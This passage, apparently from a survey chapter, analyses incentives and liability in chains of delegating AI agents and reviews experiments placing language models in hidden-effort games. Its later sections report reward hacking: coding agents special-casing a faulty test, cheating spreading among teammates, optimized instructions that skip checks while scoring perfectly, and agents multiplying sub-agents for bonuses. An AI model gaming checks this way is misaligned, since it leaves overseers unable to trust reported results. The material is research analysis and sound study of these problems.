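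Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, prove a similar limit for contests in which people and AI agents improve on each other's published work. If honestly crediting someone else looks the same as falsely crediting one's own second account, a rule that neither rewards false credit nor punishes honest credit can pay no more for credit than lying costs. They recommend paying for measured progress instead. When scores are exact, this pays a contestant the same for two improvements whether they are submitted under one name or two. Prizes for rank lack this property. In a replay of one track of a recent contest, the winner of one period would have taken both first and second prize by using two names, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000.

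Paying only for progress gives nothing to someone who made a later advance possible but made no progress themselves. Zanolini and Le suggest a royalty based on how much of the later gain disappears when the earlier change is removed. That could work for some computer code, but nobody can rerun the balloon hunt without Alice.

### Agents that can copy themselves

For people, $c$ is rarely zero, because a false recruit needs its own account and perhaps its own identity documents, and the person behind it risks prosecution. An operator of software agents can start another copy in seconds and give it a new account, so $c$ is close to zero unless someone checks who owns the account.

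Copies also make the distinction between false and real recruits less clear. Suppose an operator's agent receives the request to find a balloon and launches a copy, which finds it in a satellite image. The copy exists, and the first agent did pass the task on. Under the MIT rule, the operator would collect $3,000 without lying, or $3,500 if it had put one more copy in between. Checking that every agent on the chain really ran would not prevent this. Gandhi and colleagues' sub-agents multiplied in training for much the same reason when their parents earned a bonus for each sub-agent that succeeded.

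For this purpose, the principal needs to know who controls each agent and collects its pay. A court would need the same information to hold someone liable. The principal could then treat all of one operator's agents as a single participant and pay $2,000 for the balloon, however many copies handled the request. Ten copies that search ten different places would still earn their operator a finder's payment for every balloon they found. But an operator that can register companies as easily as it launches agents could use those companies as false identities, so the check has to reach the people or firms behind the accounts.

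## Liability passed along the chain

A principal who knows which firms are responsible for her agents can make those firms pay for bad work, but she usually has a contract with only the first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes passing liability down the chain one contract at a time.

### Signed reports and money in escrow

Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C for part of the job. B monitors C and writes a short report, which might give a quality score and the computing time C used. B signs the report cryptographically and sends it to A with the finished work. A checks the part B did itself and confirms that B verified C's part. A never inspects C, so it relies on B's ability to check C's work, which a trusted third party can certify.

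If C's mistake costs A money, A claims the loss from B under their contract, and B claims it from C under theirs. B can't excuse itself by blaming C.

A program on a blockchain holds A's payment in escrow until the job is settled. As in an optimistic rollup, B also deposits a stake before it starts, and its work stands unless A disputes it within a fixed period. To dispute it, A must put up a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. An error found after the period lowers B's reputation score but costs it no money.

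The signature proves that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it, but not that B looked at C's work, so the quality score is still soft information. Current software also lacks some of what the scheme needs. The Decoder, a news site, reports the paper's finding that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, doesn't support cryptographic verification of results.

### What B gains by signing without checking

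Tomašev and colleagues describe the scheme in words, but it is easy to recast as a game. Suppose a check costs B an amount $k$ and always reveals a fault, which C then repairs at its own expense. C's work is faulty with probability $q$. If B signs without checking, A discovers a fault with probability $p$, and B then loses $F$. B saves $k$ by signing blind and loses $qpF$ on average, so it checks only if

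$$F \;\ge\; \frac{k}{qp}.$$

Let a check cost 2, let one job in ten be faulty, and let A discover a quarter of the faults that get past B. B must then stand to lose at least 80. If it would forfeit a fee of 30 that is waiting in escrow, its stake has to be at least 50. The required loss changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Loss needed to make B check |
|---|---|
| As described | 80 |
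| B can recover half of its loss from C | 160 |
| Only one job in a hundred is faulty | 800 |
| A demands proof of B's check on a random tenth of jobs | 20 |

B's right to claim from C is meant to put the loss on whoever caused it, but as the second row shows, it also weakens B's reason to check. If B could recover everything, it would never check. That may do little harm if C can pay, because C then has a reason to get the work right. If C can't pay, B recovers nothing, so it regains its reason to check.

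The third row repeats the auditor's problem, in which checking is rarely worthwhile when the work is nearly always good. If C cuts corners whenever it expects B not to check, the fault rate settles where B is indifferent between checking and not checking, at $k/(pF)$. That is 10% when $F$ is 80 and 5% when $F$ is 160. A heavier penalty improves the work here because it falls on B, the checker, instead of C, the worker.

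In the last row, A asks for hard evidence that B checked, such as a log showing that B reran C's tests, instead of waiting for a fault to surface. B loses $F$ if it can't produce any. Losing the fee is then enough of a threat, so B needs no stake.

Because A's bond must match B's stake, a larger stake may also discourage A from disputing doubtful work. Suppose A gets its 30 back if it wins a dispute and loses its bond otherwise. With a stake and bond of 50, A will object only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50/80, or about 63%. If the stake rises to 130, as the second row requires, that threshold rises to 81%. If A disputes less often, B is less likely to be caught, and the stake has to rise again. Giving the winner the loser's deposit would help, because it would lower the two thresholds to about 38% and 45%.

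*Contractual Chains* proves that contracts between neighbours can support an efficient equilibrium in any connected network, even when people are affected by the actions of others they cannot contract with. The result requires a suitable procedure for forming and revising contracts. It also assumes that everyone's productive actions are verifiable throughout the network and that an outside party enforces the payments. The assumption of verifiability is doubtful in the chain above, where A learns about C's work mainly from B.

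For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down, without passing it on, or stop and ask the human user for fresh authority. The first option restores B's full incentive to check and means the user has to assess only one party's finances. The second gives the user more requests to review, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many start approving them without looking. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control sits in the chain only to absorb the blame.

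### Chains with too many handovers

Liability rules also affect how many agents a developer puts in the chain. Hoshino, in *The Price of Over-Delegation* (2026), models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a regulator moves first and developers respond. The regulator sets a liability share $\gamma$, which determines how much developers must bear of the cost that handovers impose on others. The developers then decide where to divide a fixed sequence of steps between agents. Each handover may lose context, add auditing work and make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

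Hoshino proves that the developers are playing an exact potential game, whatever the liability share. This means that a single function, the same for every developer, changes by exactly as much as a developer's payoff whenever that developer alone changes its decision. Developers who improve their positions one at a time therefore keep moving the function in the same direction and can't return to an earlier combination of decisions, as the solver and auditor can in an inspection game. If the number of handovers can vary continuously, there is exactly one interior equilibrium.

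The main theorem is that when $\gamma$ is below 1, developers split the work more finely than is best for society. The resulting loss doesn't depend on the length of the workflow, the productivity of the agents or the scale of the handover costs.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs two sources of error. A model does worse as its context fills up, which favours short assignments, but every handover also loses something, which favours long ones. If each agent handles $m$ steps, the loss per step that depends on $m$ is

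$$am+\frac{h}{m},$$

where $a$ measures the strain on the model's attention and $h$ is the loss from a handover. This is smallest at $m=\sqrt{h/a}$. In the paper's example of agents working through a ledger, $h$ is 0.04 and $a$ is 0.002, so each agent should handle four or five transactions.

Now suppose developers bear only a share $\gamma$ of the handover loss, and their customers bear the rest. The developers choose $m=\sqrt{\gamma h/a}$, and the total loss exceeds its minimum by the fraction

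$$\frac{(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}{2\sqrt\gamma}.$$

This formula does not contain $a$, $h$ or the number of steps. It comes from this example, not from Hoshino's model, but it is independent of scale in the same way.

| Share of handover loss that developers bear | Steps per agent | Handovers, compared with the best number | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 1.0 times | 0% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 1.4 times | 6% |
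| 25% | 2.2 | 2.0 times | 25% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 3.2 times | 74% |

The first half of the liability reduces welfare loss far more than the second half does, and enforcement costs money, so a regulator will usually impose less than 100%. Hoshino's optimal share is where enforcing a further increase would cost as much as it would save. At that share, the remaining welfare loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost.

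In the ledger example, if full enforcement costs 5% of the smallest possible loss and partial enforcement costs proportionally less, the best share is 0.84 and the extra loss from over-splitting is 0.36%. Halving the cost of enforcement raises the best share to 0.91 and cuts the extra loss to 0.10%. Spending on enforcement falls only from 4.2% to 2.3%, so it is still much larger than the extra loss.

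### What a regulator would have to measure

Developers' behavior depends on the share of the harm they expect to pay for. If the law makes them liable for all the harm but investigators trace only half of it to its source, developers expect to pay for half and behave as in the second row of the table. A regulator therefore needs to know where the handovers are, how much harm they cause to others, and how often investigators can trace that harm.

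Harm is difficult to trace because several things may have gone wrong together. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the causes of an AI agent's harmful purchase include the seller's web page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission that let the agent order, and the review cycle that let it order again. They think any liability rule first requires a record linking decisions to actions. Srinivasan (2026) proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handover between agents, showing which agent acted and what instructions it received. She adds that without reliable agent identities, the log cannot connect a harmful action to the responsible developer.

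Even counting handovers may be hard once they cost money, because a developer could relabel a sub-agent as a tool. The developer could also have one agent clear its context and continue from its own notes, which may lose as much information as a handover to another agent.

Some parties may hand work over because doing so makes it harder to tell who did what. *Delegation Chains* (Dasgupta and Maug, 2021) models an investor who hires a wealth manager, who can pass the investment decisions to someone less able than herself. She may do this even though results get worse, because the extra decision-maker makes it harder for the investor to judge her ability. A record of who made each decision would weaken this motive.

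### Who answers for a subagent

Courts have long dealt with human agents who pass on their work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the standard summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if an emergency leaves no time to ask. The agent then answers to the principal for what the subagent does.

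The law treats outsiders differently than the DeepMind scheme does. Under California Civil Code § 2351, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent isn't responsible to third persons for the subagent's acts. An outsider whom C harms might therefore have a claim against A but none against B, although B chose C. A's ignorance may not protect it. In dealings with third parties, the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows if the knowledge relates to the agent's duties (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

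The doctrine also assumes that every link is a person who can be sued. Under the American rules, a principal or agent must be an individual, an organization with legal capacity, a government, or some other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. An AI model is none of these, so Kolt uses agency law as a guide to policy without claiming that it applies directly. The rule on appointing subagents, for example, is hard to apply to an AI model because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

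If different companies operate B and C, a court can ignore the software and apply the contracts between the companies. But if B and C are copies of a model that one company runs, there is no contract between them, so B has no claim against C. The customer has a single claim, against the company, however many copies handled her task.

She may also struggle to work out which company to sue, because one may have built the model, another the tools and a third the finished service. Under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability depends partly on how much it controls the agent. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that operators could then escape liability by not controlling their AI systems. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The first question would tend to place liability on parties with access to safety tests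 and the power to change the design, and the second on parties with money.

*Acting with AI* (2026) applies existing law to a case where a user asks an agent to arrange meetings or a chance to speak at Davos, and the agent commits to a five-figure payment. If the law treats the agent like an independent contractor, the user is liable only if he controlled or knowingly approved the means, and a general request for meetings shouldn't count as approval. The developer or the firm that deployed the agent may be liable if it let the agent negotiate payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The main evidence would be the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did.

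Few such cases have reached the courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British group of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding legal statement on AI harms in England and Wales (Solicitors Journal, *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*). Singapore's regulator has published a discussion paper specifically on agents. Access Partnership's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026) describes it as among the first serious attempts by a regulator to answer the question of who is responsible.

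### Penalties larger than anyone can pay

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough money to pay the damages it could owe. Steven Shavell analysed the incentives of such parties in 1986. A party that has only $W$ to lose treats every penalty above $W$ as if it were $W$, so raising the penalty above $W$ doesn't make it more careful.

In the example with A, B and C, B had to stand to lose 80 before it would check. Suppose B is a new company whose only asset is the fee of 30 in escrow. Signing without checking then costs it 0.75 on average and saves it 2. A contractual penalty of 800 would make no difference, because B has only 30 to lose. B can also undercut solvent rivals that check properly, since their costs are 1.25 higher per job. Competition may therefore favour the firms that are least able to pay. A wealthy firm can limit its own liability by putting each of its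 agents in a separate company with few assets, much as the recruiters in the last section could invent extra names.

A poor company in the middle of a chain can also protect a rich one below it. Suppose A hires B, B hires C, and C causes A a loss of 1,000. If B has only 100, A can collect only 100 from B. A has no contract with C, so C pays the other 900 only if the law or the contracts let B's creditors take over B's claim against C.

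The stake addresses this problem because B hands over the money before it starts work. In the original example, a stake of 50 makes B check even if B owns nothing else, because the stake only has to be large enough to outweigh the cost of a check. It doesn't fully compensate A if a fault costs A 1,000.

Stakes also tie up money. At an interest rate of 10% a year, keeping 80 in escrow for a month costs B about 0.66 per job. If a year-long dispute period let A discover half of the faults instead of a quarter, B would need to stake only 40, but keeping it in escrow for the year would cost 4, twice as much as the check. This is a reason to keep dispute periods short, but B then risks only its reputation for faults that appear later. That risk is a weak deterrent if B can return under a new name.

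If each of ten firms in a chain has to put up its own 80, the chain ties up 800. Small firms may be unable to take part, and customers with little money may choose cheaper services without such protection. Tomašev and colleagues call for a guaranteed minimum of reliability for all users, and for compulsory checks on some kinds of task, such as financial transactions. Compulsory checks would also stop judgment-proof firms from undercutting other firms by skipping checks, provided someone can verify that the checks took place. Another option is insurance, which gives the victim a solvent party to claim from. But an insured firm has less to lose, so the insurer has to monitor the firm or base the premium on the firm's record.

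These incentives act on the firm that owns the money, since a fine would not obviously deter a model. Kolt warns that training a model to care about its own funds could give it interests that conflict with its user's. Kolt also argues that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which threatening the model would not fix. Threatening the firm may still help, because the firm chooses the model and decides how carefully to check its work.

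### Rating a chain by its weakest member

A market could restrict which agents may take part instead of making firms pay after a failure. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes testing every agent on how well it obeys constraints, resists fabricated claims and behaves under pressure. The agent's worst result determines its tier, which caps the total penalties it could owe on its open contracts. If the operator also had to deposit the full amount of that cap, the deposit would always cover the penalties, although the harm might still exceed them.

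An agent may delegate a task only to an agent whose tier is high enough for it, and the delegating agent remains liable for any violation. Tests expire gradually, so agents need to renew them. A chain's tier is that of its lowest-ranked member. Baxi proves that a group of agents with different weaknesses can't reach a higher tier by working together. This follows almost immediately from the definition, but it rules out the obvious trick of having a highly rated agent win the contract and pass the work to an unqualified one.

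The rule does not account for the length of the chain. Suppose top-tier agents each ruin 2% of the jobs they handle, and those in the next tier ruin 5%. If their errors are independent, a chain of ten top-tier agents fails 18% of the time, while a chain with one agent from each tier fails 7% of the time. The rule still rates the ten-agent chain higher. It also makes no allowance for checking, so a weak agent whose work a strong one verifies counts the same as a weak agent whose work nobody checks.

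The rating also depends on an accurate list of the chain's members. Baxi requires each agent to record its delegations, but an agent that secretly hires a cheaper, lower-ranked one has an incentive to leave it off the list, because listing it would lower the whole chain's tier.

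## Language models in hidden-effort experiments

Nearly every scheme so far assumes agents that weigh pay against effort. Some agents learned to do this over thousands of rounds of reward, including the algorithm that found Sreenivas and Larson's switching points and the auditor that fell silent when checking was no longer worthwhile. But a company normally uses a language model without training it further, and the model earns nothing from the job. Several recent experiments therefore put such models into games with hidden effort to see whether they play as the theory predicts.

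### Why teams do too little

The largest of these experiments starts from a model of teamwork in Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In the model, workers produce something together, and everyone sees the total output but not who contributed what.

Suppose two programmers work on the same program. Each chooses an effort $e$, which adds $e$ to the program's value and costs the programmer $e^2/2$. The value left after costs is highest when both choose 1, which produces a value of 2 and leaves 1. If they split the value equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort adds, so each chooses ½ and only 0.75 is left after costs.

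Dividing the output differently won't help. Each programmer would choose the efficient effort only if she received everything her effort added, and they can't both receive that. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument covers only smooth payment rules, and sets out a more general one. If output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so both programmers must lose enough pay to make slacking unprofitable. In the example, each would have to lose about the full value of the lost output. Their combined pay would then fall by about twice that amount, which is impossible if they always share exactly what they produce.

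The remedy is to let money leave the team. A principal could pay each programmer 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, and keep whatever they produce if they miss the target. If both work, each nets 0.4, and neither can gain by slacking while the other works. But if one expects the other to do nothing, she does nothing either, because reaching the target alone would cost her 2 and pay only 0.9. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) adds that such contracts don't generally produce efficient effort when the workers dislike risk.

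### Paying to warn another agent

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) turns this problem into a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two agents each have a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. If an agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the 13 is unsafe, it should choose the 8, but only the other agent can discover that the 13 is unsafe.

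Each agent first chooses between answering an easy question about its own list, which earns 0.35, and paying a fee $k$, normally 0.10, to learn which option on the other agent's list is unsafe. An agent that paid can post an anonymous warning. Both agents then pick an option. An agent earns 0.15 for picking the best safe option, and if both agents do so, the pair earns a further 1.00, normally split equally.

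To isolate the incentive, Malenfant gave the tested model a scripted partner that always pays, posts a correct warning and follows any warning it receives. The model then earns its 0.15 in either case, and its own choice determines whether the team succeeds. If it receives a share $\alpha$ of the team's 1.00, it does better by paying when

$$0.15 + \alpha - k \;>\; 0.15 + 0.35.$$

The boundary is therefore

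$$\alpha^* = 0.35 + k.$$

A self-interested agent facing a fee of 0.10 pays only if its share exceeds 45%. Paying was always worthwhile for the pair, because the highest fee tested was 0.40 and the total cost of paying never exceeded 0.75.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of fee and share, with 45 decisions for each. The table shows how often the models paid. "Just below" and "just above" mean that the share was 0.05 below or above the boundary.

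| Model | Just below the boundary | At the boundary | Just above | All cases where paying loses the model money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 67% | 79% | 99% | 70% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

On average, the share at which a model began to pay more than half the time was within 0.013 of the prediction for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Malenfant interpolated between shares 0.05 apart, so these figures are less precise than they look, and the differences between the three models mostly reflect what each does when both choices earn it the same amount.

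Opus also fits the theory less well than you would expect from its 0.030. It paid 15% of the time when paying would cost it 0.05, and 59% of the time when paying would cost it more. A selfish player who made occasional mistakes would pay less often when the loss was larger.

The prompt displayed the payoffs, and each of the five models correctly answered at least 99.7% of the questions about which choice paid more, so the generous models had not misread them. Fable typically wrote that keeping the reward paid better, but that it would not endanger the other agent for so small a gain. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but one would expect this behaviour if training had taught the model to put preventing harm ahead of a stated reward.

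Sol and Nemotron behaved like the workers in Holmström's model, but their prompt told them to maximize a private payoff, so they may have been following instructions rather than acting selfishly. A principal who writes the prompt can replace that instruction with a better one, but she can't if another firm runs the agent and tells it to look after that firm's income.

### Two real players

In the full game, language models control both agents, and whether it pays to check depends on what the other agent does. With the usual fee of 0.10 and an equal split, the payoffs are as follows if agents that pay also pass on and use the warnings correctly:

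| | Other agent pays | Other agent keeps its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the check | 0.55 each | −0.10, and 0.50 for the other |
| Keeps its reward | 0.50, and −0.10 for the other | 0.35 each |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to pay, and also for both to keep the reward, as with the two programmers and their target. An agent does better by paying only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will pay.

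Fable, which had almost always paid in the scripted test, paid only 27% of the time here. At a fee of 0.15 it paid 6% of the time, and at 0.40 it never paid. Its team did not succeed at any fee.

Part of the reason may be that paying does less good in the full game. With the scripted partner, a check guaranteed that the team would succeed. In the full game, if only one agent pays, the pair's total falls from 0.70 to 0.40. An agent that cared only about this total would therefore pay only if it thought the other was at least 30% likely to pay, and Fable actually paid slightly less often than that.

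Concern for the total can't be the whole explanation, because Fable paid only 56% of the time when the check was free. At that price and rate, an agent that cared only about the total should always have paid. Fable also followed the required format only about half the time, and at a fee of 0.10 a usable warning got through in 2% of opportunities. An agent that expects its warnings to fail has little reason to pay for them. Malenfant's experiments don't separate these explanations, so Fable's generosity towards a scripted partner is poor evidence of how it would treat a real one.

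Sol changed in the other direction. At fees between 0.15 and 0.30, two agents do better if both pay than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other pays, so a self-interested player would keep its reward. At fees of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, Sol paid 78%, 80% and 70% of the time, although it had never paid at a loss in the scripted test. It may have assumed that another agent in the same position would reason the same way.

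Cooperation is riskier in larger teams because the team succeeds only if every agent pays. For paying to be worthwhile in a team of ten, an agent would need to be almost 99% sure that each of the other nine will pay. Opus paid 90% of the time in pairs and 15% in teams of ten. Sol paid 96% of the time in teams of ten, but its teams succeeded in only 69% of games, which is about what one would expect if each of the ten agents independently paid 96% of the time.

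Many of the smaller models failed for reasons unrelated to incentives. Google's Gemma-2-2B paid for information 78% of the time, but the information led to a correct choice in only 9% of opportunities. A principal who saw only the failed result might conclude that the agents had shirked, and raise their reward to no effect.

### Full marks with almost no checking

Malenfant also let models improve their own instructions. An optimizer called GEPA gave each model records of its past games with their scores and prompted it to write better instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which it paid for a check fell from 51% to 0.3%.

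Muse had found a shortcut that worked because the unsafe option always had the highest visible value in the games used for optimization. The optimized instructions told the agents to skip that option and take the next best, so the agents didn't need the warnings.

To expose this reliance on visible values, Malenfant kept the optimized instructions fixed and changed the rule for which option was unsafe. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, and to zero when it was always the option with the lowest value. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89% of the time in the first version and 100% in the second. Opus had also reached 100% after optimization, with three separate sets of instructions. One set relied on paying for checks and kept working in both new versions, while the other two used the same shortcut as Muse and failed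 as it did.

As long as the pattern holds, the shortcut shouldn't be called shirking, because a pair that knows where the danger is can keep both local rewards and earn 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 each for a pair that checks. The principal sees a perfect score either way, so it can't tell from the score whether the pair checked. Similarly, a reviewing agent might learn that the bugs in a developer's test cases are always in the newest file and stop reading the other files.

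Malenfant's own optimizer, CREDIT, removes the shortcut by training on sets of games that look identical but have the danger in different places. It gives credit for a check only if the check improves the result in every game in the set. With instructions from CREDIT, Muse and Opus paid for every check and succeeded every time in all three versions. Three smaller models also relayed more information than with GEPA, but still often failed to use it. The designer must know what the agents are supposed to find out and be able to vary it, much as Rahman's principal must know which faults she planted.

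### Models that choose the contract

A language model can also play the principal. In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), some models acted as principals and chose an incentive, trust or bonus contract, and others chose how much costly effort to make under it. According to Malenfant's summary, the principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium.

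The theory recommends this to a principal who expects her agents to be selfish. But a model trained on a lot of economics might choose the textbook contract without considering how its agent is likely to behave. The choice would also be a costly mistake with an agent like Fable, which did the work in the scripted test even when doing so lowered its payoff. If deliberation does push models towards equilibrium play, results from human experiments may be a poor guide to how models behave. In Rauhut and Junker's theft experiment, for example, heavier penalties worked partly because people were imperfect strategists.

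### When honesty towards a proxy pays

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when a principal should be truthful in telling an automated proxy what she wants. The proxy, such as a bidding program or a language model, then acts for her in a market. Dube calls this arrangement the delegation stack. It puts the revelation principle into practice, but that principle works only if honesty is in the principal's interest.

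Different reports lead the proxy to different actions, which make up its range. Dube defines *within-range regret* as the best payoff the person reporting could get from any action in that range, minus her payoff after an honest report. This is exactly what she could gain by lying, so an honest report is best for her only when it already leads the proxy to the action in its range with the highest payoff for her.

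Suppose a bidder who uses a proxy values an item at 200. The highest bidder pays its own bid, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of $b$ earns her $(200-b)\,b/300$ on average, which peaks at 33.3 when $b = 100$. A safeguard that counts only 40% of any amount the proxy bids above 40 would reduce its bid of 100 to 64 and her average earnings to 29.0. If she claims that the item is worth 380, the proxy bids 190, the safeguard reduces this to 100, and she earns 33.3 on average again.

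Dube proves that no safeguard can have all three of the following properties:

- An honest report leads to something other than the best action.
- The best action is still available through some report.
- Honesty is the best policy.

The proof is that if the best action is available but an honest report doesn't lead to it, then some dishonest report does. Dube applies this to the safety layers of language models. If a filter alters a model's answer but users can still get the original answer with a different prompt, they have a reason to misdescribe what they want.

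Dube ran the auction with 25 models from five providers as proxies, none of which was told about the safeguard. Seventeen made the theoretically best bid at every reported value, apart from rounding and an upper limit of 300. With all 25, the client would have gained by exaggerating by an average factor of 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the model. With the seventeen, lying would have gained her 5.8 on average, about 15% of what she could have earned without the safeguard.

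How much she lost depended on the safeguard's design. A hard limit of 40 on every bid removed the gain from lying, but she lost 16.2 on average. In another version, five models chose from a short list of permitted bids that included the best one. Four chose it, so honesty was again more profitable, while GPT-4o bid too high.

The models in this experiment did not lie, and they acted in the client's interest. Dube calculated what lying would have earned, and once the models bid sensibly, most of the result follows arithmetically from a safeguard Dube added. The same incentive to lie could still arise in a chain of agents. If a provider's software uses a fixed rule to cut the effort spent on every job, an orchestrating agent can get a routine check done properly by calling it urgent. Once every request is labeled urgent, the provider can no longer tell which jobs matter.

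### Cheating that spreads

The agents in these games had explicit payoffs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) instead gave agents ordinary programming work and let them see what their teammates had got away with. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

One visible test for each problem had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that only the teams received, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working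 alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record who were not given it.

Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Self-interest could explain why agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, since the acceptance shows them that the check doesn't catch cheating. But when Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author, 68% of agents still cheated, compared with 96% without the line. Self-interest doesn't explain this, because a self-interested agent should have stayed honest after seeing the penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

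Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, or they may learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code fails. Both probably play a part. The same cheat spread much more when the record labelled it accepted, which supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Neither explanation requires agents to calculate their own gain, so a larger penalty might have little effect.

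In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. This looks like a trained norm that holds under social pressure, but it may not hold in every setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A principal can limit the spread of cheating. When the record left the cheat unlabelled, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating to 20%, but when the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. Replacing the agent also limited the spread. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes,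 the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and two tasks are too few to show what is typical.

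### From games to real work

In these games, effort is mostly a number in a prompt. A model in Malenfant's game writes one line whether it gives up reward for the check or keeps it. In real work, a thorough check may take hours and fill much of the model's context window, and a model may stop early because training rewarded short answers. Real jobs also rarely present shirking as a choice with the payoffs listed. An agent that skips 360 of 400 login tests may never compare its own gain with the developer's loss, so neither Sol's arithmetic nor Fable's refusal to endanger others would affect its decision.

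The wording of a game may also affect how models play. Malenfant's prompts call an option "unsafe", which is likely to trigger whatever a model has learned about preventing harm. Running the game with the same payoffs but neutral words would show how much of Fable's generosity depends on that label. Li and colleagues found that models can often recognize a test, and they may be more careful when they do.

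*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes using the games that economists use with people to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Researchers would fit a formula for what the model appears to value, such as its own payoff, equality or the avoidance of guilt, and use it to predict the model's choices under new payoffs. These predictions could fail when the partner changes. A formula fitted to Fable's choices with the scripted partner would predict that it nearly always pays for the check, but with a real partner and the same fee of 0.10 it paid about a quarter of the time. The researchers would need to vary the partner as well as the payoffs, and include some tasks in which nobody tells the model what its effort costs.
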